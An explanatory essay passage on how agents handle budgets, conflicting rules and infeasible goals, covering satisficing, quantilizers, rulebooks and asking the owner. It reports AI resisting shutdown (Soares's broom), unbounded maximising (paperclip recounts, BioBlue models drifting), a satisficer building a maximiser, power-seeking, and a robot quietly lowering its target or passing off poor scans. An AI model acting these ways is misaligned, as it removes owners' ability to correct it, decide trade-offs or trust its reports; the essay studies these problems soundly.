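*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares a limit on expected cost with one that the long-run average cost of a run must satisfy with probability one. The two are equivalent for some classes of problem, but in many others they allow different policies and have different best ones. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) adds that limits on expected values can conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of a best plan should still be best from whatever point the agent has reached. Limits on each run do not have this problem. The bridge example shows roughly how the conflict arises. A robot that has drawn one of the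 expensive runs is about to spend £2,700. If it stopped and planned again with a £2,000 limit on the current bill, it would drop the 92nd weld. Only the cheaper runs it might have drawn justify the extra spending.

However, a spending limit that must hold on every run can be very restrictive. Suppose a job nearly always costs £50, but once in a thousand times it costs £3,000, and the robot can't stop halfway. A robot that must never spend more than £2,000 can't start the job.

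### When no action satisfies every rule

Robots that move among people can get stuck in a similar way. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe a robot that must cross a crowd without taking any path it considers unsafe. The further ahead it predicts each pedestrian's movements, the larger the area that pedestrian might occupy. In a dense enough crowd, these areas cover every way forward, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. They call this the freezing robot problem.

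Trautman and Krause found the fault in predictions that treated each pedestrian's movement as independent of the robot's, rather than in the safety rule. Even very precise predictions of that kind would not solve the problem, because people in a crowd get through by making room for one another. They built a model that predicts the movements of the robot and the pedestrians jointly, and tested it on recordings of people entering and leaving a building. The model found paths much like those that pedestrians take. A designer who relaxed the safety rule instead would have accepted more danger to solve a problem caused by poor prediction.

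Sometimes a robot can't reach its goal without breaking a rule. For example, a car may have to cross a solid centre line to pass a broken-down van blocking its lane. In *Least-violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules*, Tumova, Hall and colleagues (2013) rank the rules by priority. Their method, a form of minimum-violation planning, finds a route to the destination that breaks only the lowest-priority rules possible, for the shortest possible time.

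Suppose the car's first rule is to hit nobody, its second is to stay off the pavement, and its third is to stay on its own side of the line. It can get past the van in three ways, none of which causes a collision.

| Manoeuvre | Seconds on the pavement | Seconds over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past on the inside | 2 | 0 |
| Overtake briskly | 0 | 5 |
| Overtake slowly | 0 | 9 |

The car compares the options on the highest rule first and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. The pavement rule eliminates the first manoeuvre, and the brisk overtake then does best on the line rule. A car that minimised the total seconds would have driven on the pavement.

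This method requires the car to reach its destination, so the car can't choose to wait behind the van. In the rover's problem, by contrast, the limit was fixed and goals were dropped to stay within it. A designer who sometimes wants the car to wait has to make arriving one of the ranked rules.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more flexible version for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule $r$ gives every possible outcome $x$ a violation score $r(x)$, which is zero if the outcome complies. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule $r$ on which $x$ scores worse, some higher-ranked rule $r'$ makes up for it:

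$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

The designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. They might put passenger comfort and low noise both below the lane rule without deciding which matters more. The rulebook then doesn't rank a quiet, jerky drive above or below a smooth, noisy one, and someone can settle the question later. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve earlier decisions. Adding a rule at the bottom, for example, can't reverse a preference that the higher rules have settled. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the list and leave the rest to manufacturers.

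### Wasted budgets and trivial gains

A robot that must achieve as much as it can within £2,000 has no reason to save money. After the walkway, it spends £900 on a 91st weld inspection worth £200. Speck defines a "cheapest utility-optimal" plan as the cheapest of the plans that achieve the greatest value. Choosing that plan stops the robot from paying £1,900 for 91 inspections it could have for £1,800, but the robot still does the 91st inspection because 91 inspections count as a better result than 90.

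The owner could forbid the robot to spend more than £200 on any one weld. This works, but the £200 limit is in effect a price. It is better to use both limits and prices.

 

If the robot has a £2,000 limit and a rough value for an inspection, it stops when it reaches the limit or when another inspection isn't worth its cost, whichever comes first. The rough value is enough to prevent the 91st inspection, and the limit reduces the waste when the value is badly wrong. If the owner types an extra zero in the value, for example, the robot wastes £700 instead of £7,000.

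A budget can be badly wrong too. With £500, the robot inspects 50 welds and leaves 40 on the walkway uninspected. Inspecting each of those 40 would have brought a net benefit of £190, so the total loss is £7,600. An owner who looked at the shadow price would notice the problem, but a robot that simply obeys the limit does not report it. A nearly exhausted budget may also change how much risk an agent takes.

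Ranked rules have a different weakness. The smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose the robot's first rule is to close the bridge for as few minutes as possible, and its second is to miss as few welds as possible. One plan closes the bridge for 30 minutes and inspects 91 welds. Another closes it for 29 minutes and inspects 40. The robot chooses the second plan and gives up 51 inspections to save one minute.

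This also weakens the claim that a ranking avoids setting an exchange rate between goals. If closures last a whole number of minutes and the robot can miss at most 100 welds, ranking closures above welds leads to the same choices as a penalty of 101 missed welds per minute of closure. The ranking does have one advantage, which is that it still puts closures first if the owner later adds a thousand welds, while the penalty would need to be raised.

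The usual remedy is a tolerance. If the owner counts any closure of up to 30 minutes as no violation, the two plans tie on the first rule and the robot inspects 91 welds. Sarma objects that such a threshold shows where the higher value becomes tradeable. That is true, and the problem reappears at the threshold, where the robot would choose a 30-minute closure over a 31-minute one however many welds the longer closure would save. But the owner chooses the threshold openly, in minutes, so anyone can check it or argue for a different one.

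Ranked rules have to allow some risk, because every car journey carries some chance of a collision. If a car's first rule is to make that chance as small as possible, and arriving is a lower rule, the car will stay parked. If arriving is compulsory, it will take a detour of several hours to reduce the chance by one in a billion. Either way, the lower rules hardly ever matter. The designer can prevent this by setting a chance of collision that counts as low enough, so that the car chooses among the options that meet it using the remaining rules.

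## The case for aiming at good enough

The car can stop working on its first rule once the chance of a collision is low enough. Supporters of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for stopping at an option that meets a set standard, would set a stopping point for the main goal too.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) questions economists' assumption that people can put a value on every outcome and work out which action leads to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that anyone could do this in a situation of any complexity. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller scores offers at or above that price as 1 and lower offers as 0, and takes the first offer that scores 1.

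Any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon replies that offers may come one at a time. The seller may then have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller who knew enough could still calculate the best acceptance price, which is the average amount they would get by refusing today's offer and choosing well afterwards. In an invented example, one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by day three. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. On day two the seller should therefore accept only $15,000 or more. Refusing on day one and following this plan brings $16,250 on average, so $16,250 is the best acceptance price for day one.

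The calculation is easy, but the seller must know the distribution of offers on every later day. A seller who doesn't know it can start with a high asking price and lower it in response to the offers that come in, until one meets it. Simon accepts that an agent could calculate the ideal amount of searching if it knew what resources it would need to find more options and how valuable those options would be, but he argues that agents generally don't know either.

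Standards also help an owner who can't say how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Simon lets each goal have its own minimum, as when someone choosing a job wants an acceptable salary and an acceptable climate. The bridge owner who can't weigh a village's lost day against £5,000 can still ask for at least 90 inspected welds and no closure longer than an hour. But the owner has to set a standard for everything that matters. If the insurer's requirement of 95 welds were the only standard, a plan that inspects all ten welds under the deck and 85 on the walkway for £9,850 would meet it, even though £5,400 would have been enough.

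### When checking is easier than optimising

A program that needs only a good enough plan can sometimes find one with far less computation. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Eight further moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ sequences. He looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position and checked the opponent's replies to those, so he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

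Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, proved something more exact for games in which two players move a token around a network. Each move has a cost $w$. One player wants the total to be low and the other wants it to be high. Later costs count for less, so the total is

$$w_0 + \frac{w_1}{d} + \frac{w_2}{d^2} + \dots$$

for some discount factor $d$ greater than 1. Optimising means finding the lowest total that the first player can guarantee. Satisficing means finding out whether that player can keep the total below a given threshold.

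Asking only whether a total can meet a threshold, instead of finding the best total, saves no computation in the worst case. Value iteration, the standard method for optimising, approaches the best total step by step. If the threshold is very close to the best total, the method needs about as many steps to tell them apart as it would to find the best total.

Bansal and colleagues found a faster method for cases where $d$ is a whole number. Suppose $d = 2$, costs range from −5 to 5, and the threshold is 3. After four moves, all later costs together can change the total by at most 0.625. A player whose total is 2.25 is therefore certain to end below the threshold, and one whose total is 3.75 is certain to end above it. The program only has to keep track of the totals in between, which are few enough to list. If the range of costs and the length of the threshold stay fixed, its running time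 grows in proportion to the size of the network. On about 290 test games, the optimising program solved none with 200 or more states, while the satisficing program solved games with over 50,000.

The fast method works only when $d$ is a whole number, and this restriction matters a good deal. With $d = 2$, a cost ten moves away counts for about a thousandth of its full value. A designer who cares about next month nearly as much as today would need a $d$ only slightly above 1, which the method doesn't cover.

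Satisficing also leaves more plans to choose from. Bansal and colleagues point out that a robot that must stay within its battery life doesn't need to minimize battery use, and the plan that does may fail at the robot's other tasks.

### The broom that keeps fetching water

A goal can look modest and still require unlimited effort. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, with no bonus for extra water. The broom can't be certain of the result, so it chooses the action with the highest expected score, and that score is just the probability that the cauldron is full.

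If the probability that the cauldron is full is 99.9% and the broom has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, and another bucket of water would help in either case. The owner can't count on switching the broom off, because a shutdown would lower its expected score. Soares argues that a capable enough system would therefore have an incentive to prevent a shutdown.

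The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point with a machine that has made the required number of paperclips but keeps checking its count. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the machine has miscounted, and that if it has, each recount has a 90% chance of finding the mistake, independently of the others. The machine can then correct it.

| Recounts that found no mistake | Chance that the count is wrong | Expected gain from one more recount |
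|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.09 points |
| 2 | 0.010% | 0.009 points |
| 5 | 0.00001% | 0.000009 points |

Each gain is about a tenth of the one before, but never zero. A machine scored only on the count will therefore always recount again rather than stop. Capping the score at 1 doesn't help, because the machine never reaches 1.

### Writing a stopping point into the goal

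The simplest repair is to set a threshold on the probability of success. If the owner accepts any plan with at least a 99.5% chance of success, the paperclip machine can stop after one clean recount, but the rule doesn't require it to stop. A plan in which a broom fetches 500 buckets and floods the workshop also passes, because it has at least a 99.5% chance of filling the cauldron.

Another fix is to charge the machine for effort. If a correct batch is worth £10 and each recount costs 1p, the first recount is worth 9p and the second 0.9p, so the machine stops after one. This is another form of pricing, and it limits only the kinds of effort the designer charges for.

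Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed confining powerful systems to limited tasks, which can be completed by changing a small part of the world, in a limited time and with limited effort. The broom's task might cover only this cauldron, for ten minutes, with at most 20 buckets. Such limits are easy to write for a broom, but for a system that can invent its own methods, Soares describes three open research problems: not trying too hard, which he calls mild optimisation, avoiding absurd strategies, and avoiding large unexpected side effects. He also warns that a system with a limited task may contain parts that pursue something else without limit, such as a component that keeps reducing the system's memory use.

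An agent may also drift from a stopping point that its instructions state plainly. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simulated tasks over many steps. Some tasks required them to hold quantities near a target, much as a body holds its temperature, because higher levels would do harm. The models often managed this at first, but in some runs they later began to increase one quantity without limit, and they seldom recovered. Newer models may do better, but the result still counts against the idea that a well-worded target is enough, because these models could follow it early in the run.

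### Choosing at random from the better plans

A bizarre plan can pass a score threshold as easily as an ordinary one. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is meant to deal with this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. The agent sorts these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one from that fraction at random.

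Suppose the robot has records of 1,000 inspections by human crews on similar bridges. In ten of them, the crew scratched the protective paint, which led to £5,000 of rust each time. The score doesn't count rust, so the average hidden harm is £50 a job. With $q = 0.1$, the robot keeps the 100 jobs with the highest scores and copies one of them at random. In the worst case, the crews that scratched the paint scored well because they worked fast, and all ten of their jobs are among the 100. The average hidden harm among those 100 jobs is then 10 × £5,000 ÷ 100 = £500, ten times the average for all 1,000.

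The limit holds generally. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution can make an action at most $1/q$ times as likely, so for any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a).$$

The designer doesn't need to know what $h$ is. An agent that maximised its score would have no such limit, since it could choose a plan that no crew had tried, and that plan could do any amount of hidden damage.

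*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trade-off in how selective the robot should be: being more selective raises its score but weakens the guarantee. The average scores in the table are invented net benefits before any rust.

| $q$ | Jobs in the draw | Average score | Greatest average harm | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | £16,000 | £50 | £15,950 |
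| 0.1 | 100 | £17,000 | £500 | £16,500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | £17,100 | £5,000 | £12,100 |

Here $q = 0.1$ works best. If the crews had all scored about the same, copying them at random would be better, because being selective would add risk for almost no gain.

Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee against unknown harm for the same gain in score. Subtracting points for unusual actions and then maximising doesn't provide the same safety. According to *When to use quantilization*, such an agent still tends to settle on one fixed action, and if that action is harmful, the agent takes it every time.

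These guarantees assume that hidden effects can only be bad. Some of the slower crews might have been slow because they stopped to report loose railings, which the score also leaves out. A robot that copies only the top tenth would lose that benefit. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only copying the crews without any selection carries a guarantee. But if harm has a fixed maximum, maximising may be better.

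Random choice also protects against faulty measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that can stay in any state it likes but receives false readings of how good some states are. The agent visits every state, then picks at random among those whose readings reach a threshold. If ten out of 1,000 states give false readings, the paper recommends a threshold of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 100 states then read 0.9 or more, the agent has at least a 90% chance of picking one that is really worth that much, because at most ten of those readings are false. An agent that chose the state with the highest reading might stay in a worthless state permanently.

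A designer can approximate a quantilizer without listing every possible action. *Explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, suggests drawing $N$ samples from a model that predicts the trusted behaviour, such as a language model before reinforcement learning, and using the best one. With ten samples, the tenfold limit still holds, because a plan is at most ten times as likely to appear in ten draws as in one.

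### Limits of the quantilizer

The guarantee covers only one decision. Suppose a disaster requires three particular mistakes in a row, and each crew makes each mistake 1% of the time, independently. A crew causes the disaster once in a million jobs. A robot that chooses each step separately with $q = 0.1$ might make each mistake 10% of the time, and so cause the disaster once in a thousand jobs. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for this sort of reason. A designer can avoid this by having the robot choose a whole job at once, as in the bridge example, but then the robot can't respond to what it finds along the way.

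A quantilizer can also only do what is in the trusted set. Taking the best tenth of human inspections gives a good inspection, but not a new way to reach the welds under the deck. Finding something rare requires a very small $q$. With $q$ at one in a million, the agent is about as selective as someone who tries a million plans and keeps the best, and the limit on harm is a million times the human average.

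The safety of quantilizing therefore depends largely on the trusted set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizing, among other decision rules, with a base distribution that gives every outcome the same weight. It argues that decision-makers whose choices shift with the goal they are given tend, for most goals, to gain power and keep their options open. A random draw from the top tenth of all possible outcomes doesn't remove that tendency. Any protection has to come from a distribution in which grabbing power is rare, and a record of ordinary human work may be one.

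*When to use quantilization* leaves open whether any realistic and important task meets all the conditions, and says the question now needs experiments.

### Would a satisficer build a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that a satisficer has no reason not to turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose the broom accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. Carrying the water itself gives a 97% chance, and building a second machine to maximise the chance gives 99.99%. Both plans are acceptable, and the broom may well find the second before the first, because handing a job to something that never stops working on it is an effective way to get it done. If the broom builds the machine, the owner has the kind of maximiser that the satisficer was meant to avoid.

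The argument shows that a threshold alone provides no protection, but not that satisficers will usually build maximisers. That depends on how the agent searches and what it can build. A software agent that can write and run other programs could build a maximiser, unlike a robot with a scanner and a ladder.

MIRI replies that delegating to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the people in the trusted set would hand the job to an unlimited optimiser once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ will do so at most once in 100,000 times. This is an improvement, but it gets weaker if people begin routinely delegating to powerful AI systems.

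### Where the standard comes from

Critics also call the threshold arbitrary, asking why it should be 95 welds and not 94. Some standards come from an outside source, such as a battery's capacity or an insurer's contract, so the owner doesn't have to invent a number. Otherwise, a badly chosen standard costs money, as a badly chosen price does. Going from 90 welds to 95 costs this owner £4,500 for inspections worth £1,000.

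Simon's answer was to let the standard change. People raise their aspirations when acceptable options are easy to find and lower them when such options are scarce. This makes the starting standard less important, but it also makes stopping less certain, because a robot that raised its standard after every success could keep working indefinitely.

A fixed standard has one advantage over a score that keeps rising, which is that it gives less reason to cheat to those who can comfortably meet it. A reader's comment on *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. If pay rises with every mark, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If they only have to pass a cutoff, good teachers who also care about real learning can expect to pass without teaching to the test, and only weak teachers still need to do it. The same would apply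 to a robot whose owner counts inspected welds. Once it is comfortably past the standard, it gains nothing by passing off a poor scan as an inspection, but if it is just below, one poor scan could be enough to reach the standard.

### A standard that nobody can reach

With £2,000 to spend, the robot can't inspect 95 welds at all. Simon was open about the fact that his procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examined what a satisficing program does in that position. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options that pay off with unknown probabilities, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. It gives each option $i$ the value

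$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar r_i - S),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on that option, $\bar r_i$ is its average reward so far, and $S$ is the standard. The agent always picks the option with the highest value. When some option beats the standard, the formula favours the ones the agent has tried most, so it settles down. When every option falls short, all the values are negative, and the formula favours the ones the agent has tried least.

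If two machines pay out 80% and 20% of the time, an agent with a standard of 0.5 soon stays with the better one. With a standard of 1, neither machine can satisfy it. Under the formula, the agent then balances the two shortfalls, 0.2 and 0.8, by playing the better machine four times as often. The standard keeps it playing the worse machine one time in five forever, even though it already has enough evidence to know which machine is better. It loses about 12 payouts in every 100 plays as a result.

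Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines and found the same pattern. With the standard fixed at 1, the loss compared with always playing the best machine kept growing at a constant rate. When they let the program lower the standard if the evidence showed it was too high, the loss fell. They have a mathematical guarantee for a well-chosen fixed standard but none for the version that adjusts itself, so the evidence for adjustment is limited to simple simulated games.

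Lowering the standard makes sense for a gambler, who does better playing the best machine than searching endlessly, but it can be the wrong response for the bridge. A robot that lowers its target from 95 welds to 91 without telling the owner spends £1,800 on an inspection the insurer won't accept. The owner might have preferred to borrow more money, negotiate with the insurer or cancel the job.

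## The case for reporting the problem and asking

Supporters of asking think a robot that can't meet its goal within its limits should report the problem and let its owner decide what to do. Only the owner can borrow money, negotiate with the insurer or cancel the job, and a robot that picks a smaller target without telling the owner takes those choices away.

The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell. He says in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute that when someone asks a friend to fetch the coffee, they don't mean "at all costs". They would rather have coffee than not, but they don't want the friend to empty their bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert for it. A machine built in the standard way treats getting the coffee as its whole purpose. Russell wants machines to treat it as one small part of what the person cares about, which the machine has only partial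 information about. He says in an article by the Future of Life Institute that what people ask for is "evidence for what we really want".

In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell explains how a robot could use this evidence. The request shows that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have guessed, other things being equal. The robot can act on that without knowing the person's other preferences, as long as it leaves everything else as it was. Leaving things alone is usually safe, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

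A purchase has to change the bank balance, though. Someone who asks for coffee probably has a £3 cup from a nearby café in mind. The request is good evidence that they would pay £3, but not that they would pay £80 for a taxi to the only café still open. Similarly, an owner who says "inspect every weld" may be picturing a walk along the bridge that costs £10 a weld, so the robot can't infer much from the instruction about whether to spend £900 on a single weld.

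People can also choose their actions to inform the robot. In another example from Russell's slides, a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the robot doesn't know this. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, worth $1.02, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, worth only $1.00, the robot makes 50 more of each, for a total of $51.00. The bridge owner could do something similar by adding "but ring me if any of them needs special equipment".

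### When a question is worth its cost

Quanta Magazine describes a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot estimates that the room's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to +60, with an average of +10, while doing nothing has a value of 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, letting Harriet decide raises the average to +18, because she turns the room down if its value to her is negative.

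Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove this in general. Let $U$ be the benefit to the person if the robot acts, and let doing nothing be worth 0. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\ \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\}.$$

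The first quantity is the average gain the robot would miss by doing nothing, and the second is the average loss it would risk by acting. The smaller of the two is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could lead to either a gain or a loss.

This formula assigns no cost to waiting. *Value of Information* (2026) also subtracts a cost $c$ for each question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts on what it already knows.

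Suppose the bridge owner may know of a fault in the steel under the deck. There is a 30% chance that inspecting the ten welds there is worth £2,000 each, and a 70% chance that it is worth only £200 each. The average value of an inspection is 0.3 × £2,000 + 0.7 × £200 = £740. This is less than the £900 cost, so without asking, the robot skips all ten. If it asks and the higher value applies, it inspects them and gains £1,100 on each. Asking is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 × £1,100 = £3,300, and the robot should ask if the interruption costs less than that.

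| Chance of the higher value | Without asking, the robot | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | skips the ten welds | £110 |
| 30% | skips the ten welds | £3,300 |
| 39% | inspects the ten welds | £4,270 |
| 60% | inspects the ten welds | £2,800 |
| 99% | inspects the ten welds | £70 |

Asking can keep the robot from missing valuable inspections in the first two rows, and keep the owner from paying for poor ones in the other rows. Asking helps most near 39%, where the two options are almost equally good on average.

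These figures assume the owner could raise £9,900. If the £2,000 limit is fixed, the robot can afford only one weld under the deck after finishing the walkway, and asking is worth just 0.3 × £1,100 = £330.

The robot could first ask whether the owner can spend more. On its own, this question is worth nothing, because at an average value of £740 the robot would skip the welds whatever the answer. But a "yes" would raise the value of the next question from £330 to £3,300. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that some questions are useful mainly because they make later ones useful. An agent that looks only one question ahead would miss the value of asking this one.

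### Objectives that stay uncertain

Sometimes the principal has no settled answer to give. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) argues that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people with different levels of wellbeing. Philosophers have found sets of principles that each seem hard to reject but together rank outcomes in a circle. Any complete ranking has to break at least one of these principles, and Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one choice when people disagree so much about which principle to give up.

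A smaller circle can arise on the bridge. Suppose three contractors offer these plans, and the owner considers one plan better than another if it wins on at least two of the three counts.

| Plan | Welds inspected | Cost | Bridge closed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | £9,900 | 2 hours |
| B | 95 | £5,400 | 3 hours |
| C | 92 | £6,000 | 1 hour |

Plan A beats B on welds and closure, B beats C on welds and cost, and C beats A on cost and closure. No single score can rank the winner of each comparison above the loser.

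One of Eckersley's remedies is to leave some comparisons in the objective open. At least two must stay open, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, which settles the third comparison. The other remedy is to give each comparison a probability. Every ranking of the three plans contradicts at least one of the owner's judgements, so the chances of contradicting each judgement must add up to at least 1. At least one of those chances is therefore a third or more, however the agent sets its probabilities.

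Eckersley suggests that such an agent take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule depends on how sure the agent is but not on how much is at stake. On the bridge, the robot is 70% sure that skipping the ten welds is right, a lead of 40 percentage points. With a required margin of 20 points, it would skip them without asking, although asking is worth £3,300. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of agents that ask questions until their uncertainty falls below a threshold.

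Still, the value-of-asking formula works only if the stakes are measured in one unit, and an owner who can't compare a village's lost day with £5,000 can't measure them that way. A margin may then be the best rule available. Asking also lets the person responsible for the bridge make the choice, instead of leaving it to a number that a programmer guessed.

### What a useful report contains

A useful infeasibility report lists which goals conflict, what each would cost and what the owner would have to give up. A message like "Task failed: budget exceeded" doesn't help the owner decide anything. For the bridge, the robot could report that the 90 welds on the walkway cost £10 each and the ten under the deck cost £900 each, and then offer four choices.

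| Choice | Cost | Welds given up |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the walkway only | £900 | 10 |
| Stay within the £2,000 limit | £1,800 | 9 |
| Meet the insurer's standard of 95 | £5,400 | 5 |
| Inspect every weld | £9,900 | 0 |

A planner can use the list of conflicts to work out which goals must be dropped. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* notes that each minimal correction set contains at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset.

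The report should also explain why each conflict arises, because the reason determines what the owner can do about it. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) explains a conflict by identifying the smallest loosening of a resource limit or time window that would remove it. For three welds under the deck, that is an extra £700. If no amount of money would make the goal possible, there is no such figure to report. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) explains such failures by naming a necessary intermediate step that the agent can't reach, such as getting a scanner to a weld inside a concrete pier.

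There are too many conflicts here to list separately. Any three welds under the deck are over budget, and so are any two of them plus any 21 on the walkway. That makes more than $10^{21}$ conflicts, so the report has to group similar welds to cover them all in a sentence.

### Asking a planner why not

The user may also have a question about the report, usually why the plan leaves out something they wanted. A plan-space explanation answers it by describing what all the possible plans allow. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* describes a web tool that does this. The user lists the properties a plan might have and marks some as compulsory. The tool produces a plan and shows which other properties it satisfies. When the user asks why the plan lacks a property, the tool finds the minimal conflicts that contain it. The other properties in those conflicts show what the user would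 have to give up.

In the paper's example, two trucks with three units of fuel each deliver packages, and every stretch of road uses one unit. The user has 11 wishes, and the planner finds ten minimal conflicts among them. One is between keeping the red truck off the road from the café to the packing station and having one truck deliver both packages 0 and 2. A user who asks why the red truck takes that road learns that avoiding it would mean splitting the two packages between the trucks.

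Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) report in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* that finding all the conflicts is reasonably practical on adapted competition problems, and that finding only those relevant to one question is considerably easier.

Six planning researchers from one university group tried the web tool. They knew the theory but hadn't seen the delivery problem. Each wish was worth 1 to 3 points, and they had up to ten attempts to find the plan with the most points, out of a possible 14. Only three of the six could ask why a plan lacked a property, one property at a time.

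All three participants who could ask questions reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts and four questions. The three who couldn't ask averaged 7.3 points. One of them gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5. Those who could ask also chose fewer impossible combinations, and rated the explanations 3.66 out of 5 for helpfulness.

With three people in each group, these differences could easily be chance. The scoring also made the task easier than real use, because participants knew what each wish was worth, while the tool is meant for people who can't put figures on their preferences. A later study is stronger evidence that the explanations help. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested 100 online workers in each of three settings and found that those given explanations identified better trade-offs.

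In the small study, nearly everyone began by demanding an impossible combination. Only the three participants who could ask questions filled in the feedback questionnaire, and most of them complained that they couldn't ask why a combination was impossible, because that feature wasn't ready. An infeasibility report is meant to answer that question. All three also wanted a clearer display of the answers, especially when an answer contained several conflicts.

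### Too many questions

An agent that asks about everything saves its principal very little work. Quanta Magazine raises the possibility that AI systems uncertain about human preferences will ask questions forever, or stay switched off because they are too uncertain to help.

An agent that weighs the value of each question against the burden of asking it should avoid this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested such an agent on simulated cooking tasks, where each user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's, compared with about 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Asking was almost no burden in this test, so the agent was mostly leaving out questions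 that wouldn't have improved the meal. The users were simulated, and real people may give less helpful answers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that when users could correct a wrong answer to a factual query, their agent asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead. This suggests that when the owner can cancel a platform booking for free, the robot can book it and tell the owner, but it should ask first when the deposit is non-refundable.

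How much delay a question causes also depends on who else needs the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent can search records for missing information, ask the person for it, or do other work. Suppose two agents have finished everything else and can get the information only from a manager who is available half the time. Answering one agent's question then delays the other by two periods on average.

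Counting questions is still a poor way to judge an agent. In one case Wang and colleagues work out, the records have an even chance of containing the answer, and the person is again available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so it needs the person's help half the time. An agent with work left should ask immediately and carry on while it waits. The person then answers 75% of the time, but the total cost is lower than if that agent had searched first. The bridge robot should likewise ask about the ten welds before starting on the walkway.

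A simpler way to limit questions is to set a spending level that triggers one. The owner might require the robot to ask before it spends more than £200 on any weld or more than £1,000 in total. The second level stops it from avoiding the first by splitting a large bill into small ones. Setting a trigger too low does less harm than setting a price too low, because the owner gets an unnecessary question instead of losing a valuable inspection. But a £5 trigger would produce 90 questions on the walkway alone, unless the robot combined them in one message. Firms can also change the level as circumstances change. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are scarce.

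### Unread requests and unanswered ones

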